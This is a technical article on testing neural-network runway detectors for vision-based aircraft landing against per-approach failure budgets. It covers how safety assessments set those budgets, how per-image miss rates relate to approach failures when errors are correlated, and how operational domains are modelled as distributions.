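# Testing a neural runway detector against a per-approach failure probability: sample sizes, rare-event methods and the limits of sampling

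## What a runway detector does and where its failure budget comes from

A runway detector is a neural network that locates a runway in an image from an aircraft's camera, usually by drawing a box around the runway or marking its four corners. It is part of a vision-based landing system, which uses these images to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway and guide the aircraft or its pilot to a landing. Aircraft can already get this guidance from the Instrument Landing System (ILS), which sends out radio beams from antennas beside the runway, or from satellite navigation such as GPS, which gives a position anywhere. But some airports lack the ground equipment for ILS, and jamming or spoofing can disrupt satellite navigation. A camera depends on neither, so it is an attractive backup.

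Before such a system enters service, its makers have to show that it fails rarely enough. For the detector, this might mean failing on at most one in 10,000 approaches, where an approach is one descent towards one runway. This limit is the detector's failure budget, and it comes from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. In that assessment, engineers treat the detector as something that fails with a probability, which they do not usually do with software.

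Several companies are working on these systems, mostly at the research stage. Airbus (2026) describes its Vision Landing Application as an additional and independent source of position, and as "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification". SAE International's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) reports that the company showed it at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June. Airbus's earlier demonstrators began in 2018 with ATTOL, a project on taxiing, taking off and landing by image recognition. The French equipment maker Safran is studying how to add cameras to airliner navigation, and Stanford University is working with A³ by Airbus on error bounds for camera-based positions. Two smaller companies, Daedalean and Xwing, published the most detailed accounts of a detector inside a landing system. Daedalean is a Swiss firm that flew its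 system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2021, and Xwing is a Californian developer of autonomous cargo aircraft.

### From camera image to aircraft position

Xwing's engineers, with a Stanford co-author, set out a typical design. In the system that Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe, an image passes through five components:

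1. The camera driver takes images from the sensor and feeds them to the rest of the system.
2. The runway detector, the only learned component, outputs the four corners of each runway it finds, with a confidence score. Xwing's version discards anything that scores below 0.7.
3. The pose estimator turns the corners into the position and orientation of the aircraft, which engineers together call its pose.
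4. The tracker, which is conventional software, follows the corners from one image to the next and steadies the result.
5. The health monitor runs plausibility checks. Is the confidence high enough? Is this the expected runway? Do the corners make geometric sense, and has the estimated position suddenly jumped?

The pose estimator relies on the fact that surveyors have already measured where the runway's corners are. Given those coordinates and the camera's focal length, a computer can work out where each corner would appear in the image from any supposed pose. The estimator searches for the pose that brings these computed corners closest to the detected ones. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write this as a least-squares problem:

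$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left\| \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \right\|^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the detected position of corner $k$ in the image, $\xi_k$ is its known position on the ground, $\beta$ is a candidate pose, and $\Sigma_k$ is the network's estimate of the uncertainty in $\hat{y}_k$, used so that less certain detections get less weight.

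Four corners give eight numbers (two image coordinates each), while a pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The two extra numbers make a consistency check possible. If no pose fits the four corners well, at least one corner is probably wrong, and the system can reject the image. Satellite receivers have long used the same idea to catch a faulty satellite, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapted it to runway images. The check can't detect some combinations of corner errors because they look exactly like a view from a different pose. The estimator then returns that wrong pose, the corners fit it perfectly, and the check passes. A position error that exceeds the tolerable limit while the check passes is called "hazardous misleading information".

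In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues describe how Daedalean divided the work differently. One network finds the runway, and a second measures its shape in a small crop of the image. The second network does not rely on the four corners alone, partly because trees can hide them and partly because a small error in one corner causes a large error in the altitude estimate, which depends on the angle between the runway's two sides.

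### Missed, false and misplaced runways

A detector can miss a runway that is in view, report one that is not there, or find the right runway but misplace its corners. Daedalean's test flights in Florida produced examples of the first two errors. FAA pilots reported that in evening light they could see a runway that the system did not detect. On another flight, while the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends.

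Misplaced corners are harder to notice because the system keeps producing guidance that looks normal. A wrong position also doesn't prove that the corners were misplaced. On one of Daedalean's approaches, the system placed the aircraft slightly too low and too near because the database it uses for scale had the wrong runway width.

Some of these errors can do much more harm than others. Balduzzi and colleagues rated each of them for a system that advises a pilot in daylight and good visibility. They rated a missed runway as minor because the pilot can land by eye, and a false detection as minor because the pilot can see that the display isn't showing the runway. They rated wrong guidance without a warning as major. For a system that lands the aircraft by itself, they raised the rating for unwarned wrong guidance to catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground with nobody aware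 of a problem. They still rated failure to detect a runway as minor, assuming that the aircraft had another way to land.

A failure budget for missed runways therefore covers only the least severe kind of detector error. Evidence that a network almost never misses a runway does not show how accurately it places the runway's corners.

### How a safety assessment arrives at a number

Aircraft engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists each system's functions, how each function could fail, and how bad the worst credible effect would be. They class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's work, and a catastrophic one can kill people. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts the two ends of the scale at one per thousand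 flight hours for minor failures and one per billion for catastrophic ones. The scheme is formally optional, since the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) presents its guidance for large aeroplanes as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one.

Durand and colleagues give a short version of such an assessment for an autonomous aircraft.

| Function | Failure | Severity | Required probability per approach |
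|---|---|---|---|
| Provide attitude | Erroneous pitch angle | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ |
| Provide heading | Loss of heading | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ |
| Provide location | Erroneous latitude | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ |
| Determine height above ground | Loss of estimate | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ |
| Provide runway detection | Runway not detected | Major | $10^{-4}$ |

They call the table notional, and the figure in the last row is only an example. In a conference talk the same year, Durand used one failure in 100,000 approaches for the same function, also as a "notional number". A budget ten times smaller takes roughly ten times as much plain testing to support. The stricter number fits better with the industry chart that Durand and colleagues reproduce, which puts major failures between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. An aircraft that made one approach per flight hour and whose detector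 missed the runway on one approach in 10,000 would exceed the upper end of that band tenfold.

The hazard assessment covers aircraft functions, and a detector is only one component behind a function. Engineers connect the two with a fault tree, which puts the unwanted event at the top and the failures that could cause it below. If any one of several failures is enough to cause an event, their probabilities approximately add when they are small, and if two failures must occur together, their probabilities multiply, provided they are independent. Working down the tree, engineers assign each component a share of the probability allowed for the top event.

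Thys, Macabiau and colleagues work through this arithmetic in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* for an airliner that switches to its cameras when satellite navigation drops out. They start from an acceptable rate of $10^{-8}$ aircraft lost per approach. They assume one accident for every ten incidents, which allows $10^{-7}$ incidents per approach. They split this equally between wrong guidance and loss of guidance, giving $5 \times 10^{-8}$ each. Their model also assumes that the crew recovers from all but one in seven cases of wrong guidance and all but one in 2,000 losses of guidance, which raises the limits to $3.5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$ per approach, respectively.

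The allowance for wrong guidance includes $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for errors that the navigation system has to catch by its own monitoring. While the system navigates by camera, the analysis assigns $4 \times 10^{-8}$ of that to unusually large but ordinary measurement noise, which leaves $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ for vision faults such as picking out a feature of the wrong runway. (The article prints $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, but then the two shares do not add up to the total.) Thys and colleagues assume that such faults occur on 1.6 approaches in 10,000. A fault does harm only if the monitor also misses it, so the two probabilities multiply, and the monitor may miss at most one fault in a thousand. If the true fault rate were ten times higher, the monitor could miss at most one in ten thousand. The assumed rate is the weak point, because Thys and colleagues rounded it up from a value suggested in earlier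 work and say that nobody yet has the operating experience to establish it.

The same article also allows the vision equipment to fail to produce a measurement of a visible runway on one approach in ten. This limit is very loose because satellite navigation is the main source of guidance in that design, so a camera that finds nothing matters only when satellite navigation has also failed. For nearly the same event, Durand and colleagues allow only one in 10,000. The difference reflects what else is on board to guide the aircraft and has little to do with neural networks. A failure budget therefore applies to a detector in a particular aircraft with a particular set of backups, and it has to be worked out again if the same network is moved to another aircraft.

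### Why a deterministic network can have a failure probability

Hardware has a failure probability because parts wear out and break at unpredictable times. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in a program produces the same error whenever the same inputs recur, so the remedy is to find and correct it. Aviation standards therefore prescribe how carefully developers must work instead of setting a failure rate for software. Their development assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D, for software whose failure would have minor effects. At stricter levels, developers must provide more evidence that each requirement traces to specific lines of code and tests of those lines, and that all the code serves a purpose. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the standards deliberately avoid the notion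 of software failure probability and that the recommended practice for fault trees leaves out software errors.

A neural network fits badly into this scheme. Its behaviour comes from millions of weights that training adjusted to fit example images, and nobody can point to the weights that implement a given requirement. Nobody expects the network to be right on every image either. Developers stop training when it does well enough on images it has not seen, and some errors remain.

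A network can have a failure probability even though its weights stay fixed after training and the same image always yields the same output. Pai treats the network as deterministic and attributes the randomness to the inputs, since chance decides which ones turn up in service. The failure probability is the share of all possible inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, that the network gets wrong.

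An ordinary program with a bug also fails on a fixed set of inputs, and its surroundings determine which inputs it receives, so the same mathematics would apply. But engineers can trace a bug to a line of code and remove it, and the whole development process aims to leave none. With a network, they cannot list the remaining bad inputs, and retraining to fix some of them may create others. A probability therefore describes the network's failures better than a claim of correctness would. Pai concedes that putting such an event into a fault tree departs from normal practice, and adds that the probability stays constant only as long as the mix of inputs does.

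The failure probability is required in addition to careful development. Durand and colleagues assign their detector both level C and the $10^{-4}$ failure probability, and Europe's aviation regulator regards a failure estimate as necessary but not sufficient.

### The budget as an average

To make the target precise, we need to define an operational domain and an operational model. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the detector is meant to work: which runways, weather, times of day, distances and descent angles. (Regulators call the version specified for the component its operational design domain, or ODD.) The operational model is a probability distribution over those conditions, giving how often each occurs. Durand and colleagues ask for both under the single name of ODD, but it helps to keep them separate because two airlines could share an operational domain and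 meet its conditions in very different proportions. Published work often gives little detail about either. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents runway image datasets, studies of vision-based landing rarely describe their ODD in any detail.

Now let $x$ stand for everything about one approach that affects the images, let $p(x)$ be its probability under the operational model, and let $\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)$ equal 1 if the detector fails on that approach and 0 if it does not. Pai's definition, applied to approaches, gives the per-approach failure probability, and the budget sets a ceiling on it:

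$$p_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)\, p(x) \le 10^{-4}$$

For quantities that vary continuously, such as distance, an integral replaces the sum.

A hypothetical example shows how the average failure probability depends on the weather. Suppose that 99% of approaches take place in clear air, where the detector fails on one in 100,000, and 1% in haze, where it fails on one in 200. The average is about 0.6 in 10,000, which is within the budget of one in 10,000. If haze affects 3% of approaches instead, the average rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the same network exceeds the budget. In both cases, the probability of failure on an approach through haze is one in 200, fifty times the budgeted figure.

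The formula also requires each approach to count as either a failure or a success. Daedalean's camera took six images a second, and the standard approach in the analysis by Thys and colleagues lasts 150 seconds. At that rate one approach yields 900 images, and even a good detector would probably miss the runway in some of them.

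## What counts as a failed approach

To get from a per-image miss rate to a per-approach failure probability, a tester needs a rule for which patterns of misses count as a failure, and also needs to know whether misses tend to occur on the same approaches. Suppose a detector misses the runway in one image in ten, each miss is independent of the others, and an approach contains 900 images. The detector will fail practically every approach if a single miss counts as a failure, but practically none if it has to miss the runway in all 900 images.

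The tester should define a failed approach before running the test, since anyone who has seen the results can find a definition under which the detector passes.

### Choosing the rule

A definition of a failed approach must first specify which images count. Balduzzi and colleagues specified that Daedalean's system should give guidance between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, in daytime, with the sun more than 5° above the horizon and visibility of at least 4 km. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers that stretch in about a minute, so at six images a second only about 370 images count. Some misses fall outside these limits. At the end of the second test flight with the FAA, the detector could not find the runway in low light. That landing does not count as a failure under these limits, which is fair as long as nobody relies on the system in such light.

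The tester also has to set the distance by which the system must have found the runway. On the first approach of the flight tests, the system began giving guidance at about 1.9 nautical miles. On the seven approaches it made to one runway during the evening flight, guidance began at about 1.4 nautical miles and then progressively later as the light faded, though always before 1 nautical mile. All eight approaches fail if the rule requires guidance from 2 nautical miles, and all pass if it requires guidance from 1 nautical mile.

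A detection also has to be in roughly the right place. Testers usually measure this with intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A common cut-off is 0.5, which is the score of a box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side. The cut-off should depend on how much error the next component can tolerate. Daedalean's system enlarges the box to three times its size before it crops the image for the second network, so the crop can contain the whole runway even if the box is badly placed. In a design that computes the aircraft's position directly from the detected corners, a box can pass the overlap test while the corners are too far off to use.

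Isolated misses often do no harm. Daedalean's tracker starts following a runway after several detections, then predicts where it should appear when the detector misses it. The tracker drops the runway only after a set number of images without a detection, so the rule for a failed approach should concern gaps long enough to interrupt guidance. The rule should also give the gap length in seconds, because the duration of a given number of misses depends on how often the detector runs. In the test flights, the system lost the runway for a few seconds during sharp turns, and the slow onboard computer ran the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. At that rate, five misses in a row last seven seconds, compared with less than one second at six images a second.

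Whether false detections count as failures can change the result of a test. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold produces fewer misses but more false detections, so a developer could pass a test that counts only misses by lowering it. False detections can also leave an aircraft without guidance. On two approaches at Vero Beach in Florida, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never settled on the right one, so it gave no guidance. A false detection may be minor when the system only advises a pilot, but it can be more serious when the system has other functions. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studied a system that steers the aircraft along the runway after touchdown, and they rated both lost and misleading output as catastrophic.

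A complete rule might be that an approach fails if the system has not locked on to the correct runway by 1 nautical mile, or if it then loses that runway for more than ten images in a row before 0.3 nautical miles. A lock on anything else counts as no lock. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones would depend on how much time the aircraft needs to correct its path or break off the landing.

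### From a budget to a per-image requirement

Pai shows how to derive a per-image requirement once the rule is in place. The example is a network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn a distracted crew.

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, and the network has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, which gives the system 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. The allowed failure probability is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation, which is half of a per-flight limit because a flight encounters two signs on average.

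Pai then treats the images as independent, each with the same miss probability $p$. The probability of failure is the probability of 7 or more misses, which the binomial formula gives:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ misses, and $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to place them among the 12 images. The sum reaches the budget when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1. A network that misses the sign in one image in ten would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000 ($5 \times 10^{-5}$), which is a quarter of the budget.

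The tolerable miss rate is sensitive to how many misses count as a failure. It would fall to about 0.087 if six misses were enough, and rise to about 0.177 if it took eight. Pai leaves false detections to later work and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave these out.

### When misses fall on the same approaches

With the same rule, 12 images per approach and the same budget, a lasting condition such as haze or low sun might raise a runway detector's miss rate to 0.9 on 1% of approaches. On the other 99% the miss rate is 0.092, so the average is still 0.1. Misses within any one approach are also still independent. But nearly every affected approach fails, because a detector with a miss rate of 0.9 almost never finds the runway in at least 6 of the 12 images. About 1% of all approaches therefore fail, which is 50 times the budget and 200 times the figure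 from the binomial formula.

The same average miss rate is compatible with a very wide range of failure probabilities, depending on how the misses fall:

| How misses fall across approaches | Average miss rate | Probability of 7 or more misses in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One or two on every approach | 0.1 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| Miss rate of 0.9 on 1% of approaches, 0.092 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.01 |
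| All 12 images on a tenth of approaches, none on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly 7 images on 17% of approaches, none on the rest | 0.1 | 0.17 |

The last row gives the largest share of approaches that could mathematically fail at a miss rate of 0.1. An approach then has 1.2 misses on average, and a failure takes seven, so at most 17% of approaches can fail. To guarantee the budget whatever the pattern of misses, a developer would need a miss rate of about one in 8,600.

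A lasting condition can matter even if it is rare. If the miss rate is 0.1 on ordinary approaches, a condition that raises it to 0.9 uses up the rest of the allowed failure probability when it affects only about one approach in 6,700. The average miss rate then rises from 0.1000 to 0.1001, and detecting that change would take millions of independent images.

Pai knows that consecutive video images are not independent but defends assuming that they are with two arguments. The first is that the network is deterministic, so its results can range from right on every image to wrong on every image. Random errors lie between these extremes, so Pai argues that requirements derived from random errors are the minimum needed and that any network that meets them will also meet the budget. The second argument is that the binomial formula only sets the requirements. Developers must verify the network on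 realistic, correlated images, and Pai says they cannot use the binomial assumptions for this.

The first argument does not work if the requirement is a miss rate. The detector in the haze example meets the requirement of 0.1 but exceeds the budget fiftyfold. It lacks only independence. It satisfies the other conditions that Pai checks, since every image in a randomly chosen approach has the same miss probability. Among detectors with a miss rate of 0.1, random errors are close to the best case. They do lie between always right and always wrong, but those extremes have miss rates of 0 and 1.

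The second argument is sound, but it leaves 0.1 as a design target. Pai's requirements also include the budget itself, a failure probability below $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. Developers can check that only by running the system on whole sequences and counting failures, not by showing that the network detects 90% of signs in separate images.

Another requirement on the list comes closer to catching a lasting condition. It limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. A set affected by haze would exceed this limit, but so would any set with three or more misses. About one set in nine has that many even when misses are independent at a rate of 0.1, so the limit would fail far too many good sequences if it were applied to each sequence individually.

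### How long errors last in flight

How far real errors depart from independence has to be measured. Balduzzi and colleagues had reasons to expect either correlated or independent errors. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a scene that is hard in one is probably hard in the next. But a network can also fail on one image and succeed on the next, almost identical one.

They measured the errors of Daedalean's second network, the one that works out the runway's shape, so the result is only indirect evidence about missed runways. Their measure was the autocorrelation $\rho(t)$, which describes how strongly the error in one image is related to the error $t$ images later. It is 1 for a perfect relationship and 0 for none. Adding up the autocorrelations gives the integrated autocorrelation time:

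$$\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{M} \rho(t)$$

Here $M$ is a cut-off that excludes the noisy estimates at long separations. The result is roughly the time between one error and the next unrelated one. Averaged over the real approaches in the training data, it was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the five reported quantities, or 16 to 21 images at six images a second. For estimating an average error, the 900 images of a 150-second approach are therefore equivalent to only about 43 to 55 independent ones. Individual approaches varied a lot. On one at Buochs in Switzerland, the times ranged from 0.6 seconds for one quantity to 6 seconds for another.

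If the sign detector's misses lasted as long as this, all 12 of its images would fall within one correlation time. Its failure probability would then be closer to the 10% in the table's fourth row than to the binomial figure.

Even these measurements do not capture the most dangerous kind of correlation, which comes from an error that lasts the whole approach. The calculation subtracts each approach's average error, and this removes any constant error. In the haze example, misses within an affected approach occur independently at a rate of 0.9, so the calculation would find no correlation. The figure of about three seconds applies only to passing errors and does not limit how long other errors can last.

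### What tracking and filtering can remove

Balduzzi and colleagues also modelled how single-image misses can make the system miss a runway completely. In their model, this happens if the detector never produces enough consecutive detections for the tracker to lock on while the runway is in view. The probability of this falls steeply the longer the runway is in view. They assumed "for simplicity" that images are independent, and noted that a complete assessment would add correlations.

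Under that assumption, if a detector has a miss rate of 0.1, each additional consecutive miss that the tracker allows before dropping the runway would make an interruption about ten times less likely. Over five minutes, the probability of an interruption would be about 0.016 if the tracker drops the runway after five misses in a row, and about $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ if it drops the runway after ten. Developers could then meet almost any budget by making the tracker wait slightly longer. But five more images last only 0.8 seconds. If misses persist for about three seconds, as the second network's errors did, another five are quite likely after the first five.

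Their formula for the time to a lock shows how much a lasting condition changes the picture. If the tracker needs $n$ detections in a row and the miss rate is $p$, the average wait, in images, is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

With $n = 5$, the wait is about 7 images (1.2 seconds) at a miss rate of 0.1 and about 111,000 images (more than five hours) at a miss rate of 0.9. At the higher rate, the aircraft would almost certainly land or turn away before the system locked on.

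False detections follow the same pattern. The tracker would accept random ones only if they lined up by chance across several images, which is extremely unlikely under the model. Real objects that look like a runway, such as a stretch of road, produce a consistent track, so the tracker accepts them. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, all the false detections in the flight tests were of real objects. The model's low probability therefore applies to a kind of error that did not occur in those flights.

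A Kalman filter follows the tracker and the second network. It combines each new position estimate with a prediction from the aircraft's motion, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Balduzzi and colleagues simulated it on one straight and one curved approach, running each 20 times. The unfiltered positions were noisy, especially on the curved approach. A two-second moving average reduced the noise but left some outliers, and the Kalman filter removed the large ones.

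These simulations drew a new, independent error for every image, with an average close to zero, which is the kind of error a filter handles best. A two-second average would reduce errors that last three seconds much less, and it would not reduce a constant error at all. In the flight data, the errors on one runway were consistently biased, most likely because the network had too little training data for it. Balduzzi and colleagues left this runway out of the error figures they used in the simulations, and explained that the bias would have shifted the estimated glide slope up or down. For correlated errors, they suggest finding the cause, including the correlation in the analysis, or using filters designed for it. Removing a constant bias requires either a better network or a second source of position, because every image contains the same error.

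### Scores for single images

Safety proposals still often score single samples. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) proposes an "exceedance rate" for networks that predict a quantity, defined as the share of test samples on which the error exceeds a safety threshold. For failures with major effects, Dalla Corte would allow slightly less than 5% overall and up to 7.5% in the subgroups where the network does worst, because a good average can hide poor performance in a subgroup. The subgroup limit would catch the haze example if haze were one of the subgroups. But the rate still measures only the share of bad samples, so 5% could mean a few brief errors on every flight or a complete failure on one flight in 20.

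Published work on runway detectors has the same gap. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, estimated a runway detector's failure probability using a statistical model to choose the tests. Each test was one simulated image, defined by the aircraft's glide angle and its distance from the runway, and a failure was a missed runway. The result is a per-image miss rate averaged over angles and distances. Yet Durand and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the Moss paper, state the detector's allowed failure probability per approach.

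A detector can miss the runway in very few images and still fail every approach. Suppose it always misses the runway between 3.45 and 3.55 nautical miles, and only there. Moss and colleagues give more weight to shorter distances, where the aircraft is more likely to need a detection, and under their weighting this band accounts for about 2 images in 10,000. But every approach that begins farther out passes through the band. At 100 knots the crossing takes 3.6 seconds, which at six images a second means about 22 misses in a row. If more than ten misses in a row at any distance count as a failure, all of these approaches fail, but none fails if the rule covers only the last 2 nautical miles.

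A tester can measure the per-approach failure probability directly in a simulator. For each approach, the tester draws the runway, the weather and other conditions that last the whole approach once, runs the detector and tracker on every image along the descent, and records a single pass or failure. Each result requires hundreds of images instead of one, and the tester needs a distribution over whole approaches, including how conditions change during them.

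## Describing the operational domain as a distribution to sample from

An operational domain usually starts as a list of permitted conditions, such as daylight, good visibility and a runway with standard markings. A pilot can use the list to decide whether to switch the detector on. A tester cannot draw approaches from it, because it does not give how often each condition occurs or which conditions occur together. To turn the list into an operational model, the tester has to take four steps:

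1. Choose parameters that describe an approach, such as the runway, the time of day, the weather, and the aircraft's distance, glide angle, lateral offset and attitude (its pitch, roll and yaw).
2. Set a range for each parameter.
3. Assign frequencies to the values within each range.
4. Specify how the parameters depend on one another.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, quote a definition of the operational design domain (ODD) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It defines an ODD as the operating parameters "together with the range and distribution" in which the component should work, taking account of dependencies between the ranges.

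Engineers often stop after the second step. Torens and colleagues defined an ODD for a network that detects people on an air taxi's landing site, and tested the network on a drone. They limited the altitude to between 20 and 50 metres, the speed to 10 metres per second and the camera's tilt to 10° either way. They based these ranges on the available training data and engineering judgement, but did not specify how often values within them occur. With such a definition, a tester can check whether a flight is inside the domain but cannot calculate an average over it.

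### Parameters and ranges

One of the few published operational domains for runway detection comes from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset of mostly synthetic images. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the ranges for the first version, and *LARD 2.0* later revised them. Both versions limit the aircraft's attitude and confine its position to a cone that widens with distance from the runway.

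| Parameter | First version | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway | 280 to 6,000 m from the runway threshold |
| Glide angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral angle from the centreline | Up to 4° either side | Up to 3° either side |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | Up to 10° either way | Up to 24° either way beyond 2,500 m, then up to 18.5° |
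| Roll | Up to 10° either way | Up to 30° either way beyond 4,500 m, up to 15° between 4,500 and 2,500 m, then up to 10° |

At 6,000 m, a lateral angle of 3° puts the aircraft about 314 m to one side of the runway's extended centreline. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. In LARD 2.0, the roll limits depend on distance, since an aircraft may still be turning when it is far from the runway but should be nearly level close to it.

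The LARD 2.0 team began with the world's 300 busiest airports and removed those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260 airports with about 980 runways. The team also kept to good weather, partly because some of its image sources cannot render night or bad weather. Cappi and colleagues had already restricted their domain to "clear daylight" after choosing Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They did not consider the restriction critical, and they later added a flight simulator that made it unnecessary. A domain set this way reflects what an image generator can show, but an airline would also have to land in other conditions.

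### Checking data against the domain

Cappi and colleagues turned their domain into requirements that an engineer can check. The detector receives only an image, so they first translated flight conditions into properties of images. The same kind of projection that a pose estimator uses converts the cone into a range of runway positions, shapes and sizes in the image. Weather conditions correspond to ranges of brightness and contrast.

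They then set four requirements, following a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft:

- **Source suitability:** synthetic images must be close enough to what the aircraft's camera would record.
- **Completeness:** the data must cover the domain.
- **Representativeness:** the data must cover the full range of each parameter, and the values must follow the specified distribution.
- **Accuracy:** the labels must mark the runway precisely and unambiguously.

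To check completeness, Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions and found that they spanned the whole cone. They also mapped the airports, which were spread around the world. These checks can reveal empty parts of the domain, but not images outside it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compared the 12,212 training images of the first LARD dataset with the same cone and found only 7,868 (64%) inside it. They could check only position and attitude, because the dataset has no information on weather or lighting.

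Representativeness is harder to check. Cappi and colleagues found similar distributions of runway position and size in the training and test images, but for this comparison they assumed that the test images represented the domain faithfully. The two sets would still match if both had the same unrealistic mix of conditions. Checking representativeness requires an outside record of what aircraft encounter. Cappi and colleagues point to the weather at each airport, which differs between Toulouse and Montreal, for example, and recorded air traffic, from which engineers can build typical scenarios, as possible sources.

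### Covering the domain and representing it

A dataset can cover a domain well without matching how often each condition occurs in operation. For each runway, the LARD 2.0 team drew ten random poses in each of three distance bands, sampling each parameter uniformly from its range. This works well for training a detector or looking for its weak spots, because unusual angles get as many images as common ones, but the mix is very different from that of ordinary flights. About 29% of the draws have a glide angle within 0.5° of the usual 3°. The share is 68% in the operational model that Moss and colleagues used, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5°, and 90% with the 0.3° standard deviation that Durand and colleagues used. In LARD 2.0's farthest band, the aircraft is banked by more than 15° in half of the draws.

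An error rate on LARD 2.0 is therefore not a failure rate per operational approach. It gives equal weight to every runway and every permitted angle, while aircraft use some far more than others. It also counts each image separately, and ten scattered poses in a distance band do not form an approach.

A tester can correct the mix by reweighting. This involves dividing the domain into groups, called strata, and measuring the failure probability in each one separately. If $p_k$ is the failure probability in stratum $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of operational approaches that belong to it, the average is

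$$p_{\text{fail}} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

In a hypothetical test, a tester simulates 100,000 whole approaches in each of three kinds of light:

| Light | Failures in 100,000 approaches | Share of approaches in service | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sun | 2 | 90% | 0.18 in 10,000 |
| Low sun | 20 | 9% | 0.18 in 10,000 |
| Dusk | 200 | 1% | 0.20 in 10,000 |

The unweighted result is 222 failures in 300,000 approaches, or 7.4 in 10,000, far above a budget of one in 10,000. The reweighted result is 0.56 in 10,000, within the budget. The tester can also reuse the results for another operator. If that operator made 10% of its approaches at dusk and 81% under a high sun, its average would be 2.3 in 10,000, which is over the budget.

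Reweighting corrects only the proportions between strata. Suppose most simulated dusk approaches face west, into the sunset, while most real ones face east. The estimated failure probability for dusk would then be wrong, and reweighting the dusk stratum would not correct it. Reweighting also cannot supply a failure probability for a stratum that the tester never simulated.

### Dependences and recorded flights

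Cappi and colleagues use a definition of representativeness that considers the distribution of each parameter separately. Matching each distribution is not enough if the detector has trouble with combinations of conditions. Suppose that haze affects 10% of approaches, low sun also affects 10%, and the detector fails only when both are present. With these same individual frequencies, the detector fails on 1% of approaches if the two conditions are independent, 10% if they always occur together, and none if they never do.

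One way to include dependences is to draw the conditions in order, each given the ones before it:

$$p(x) = p(\text{runway}) \; p(\text{time} \mid \text{runway}) \; p(\text{weather} \mid \text{runway, time}) \; p(\text{track} \mid \text{runway, time, weather})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The tester first draws a runway in proportion to its traffic, then a time from that runway's schedule, then weather from the airport's records for that time and season. Last, the tester draws a track, the whole sequence of positions and attitudes along the descent. A steady crosswind then turns the aircraft's nose to the same side throughout the approach, whereas in LARD 2.0 the yaw in one image is unrelated to the yaw in the next. The tester does not draw a distance, because each approach passes through every distance from its starting point to the runway.

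Recorded flights can supply much of this. Many aircraft broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B, and the LARD 2.0 image generator accepts tracks from such recordings in place of random poses. A large collection of tracks would show the traffic on each runway at each hour and how glide angles and lateral offsets vary between flights and during each approach. Airport weather reports can supply the conditions at the time. Standard ADS-B position and velocity messages do not include pitch or roll, so the tester has to take these from onboard flight recorders or calculate them with a model of the aircraft.

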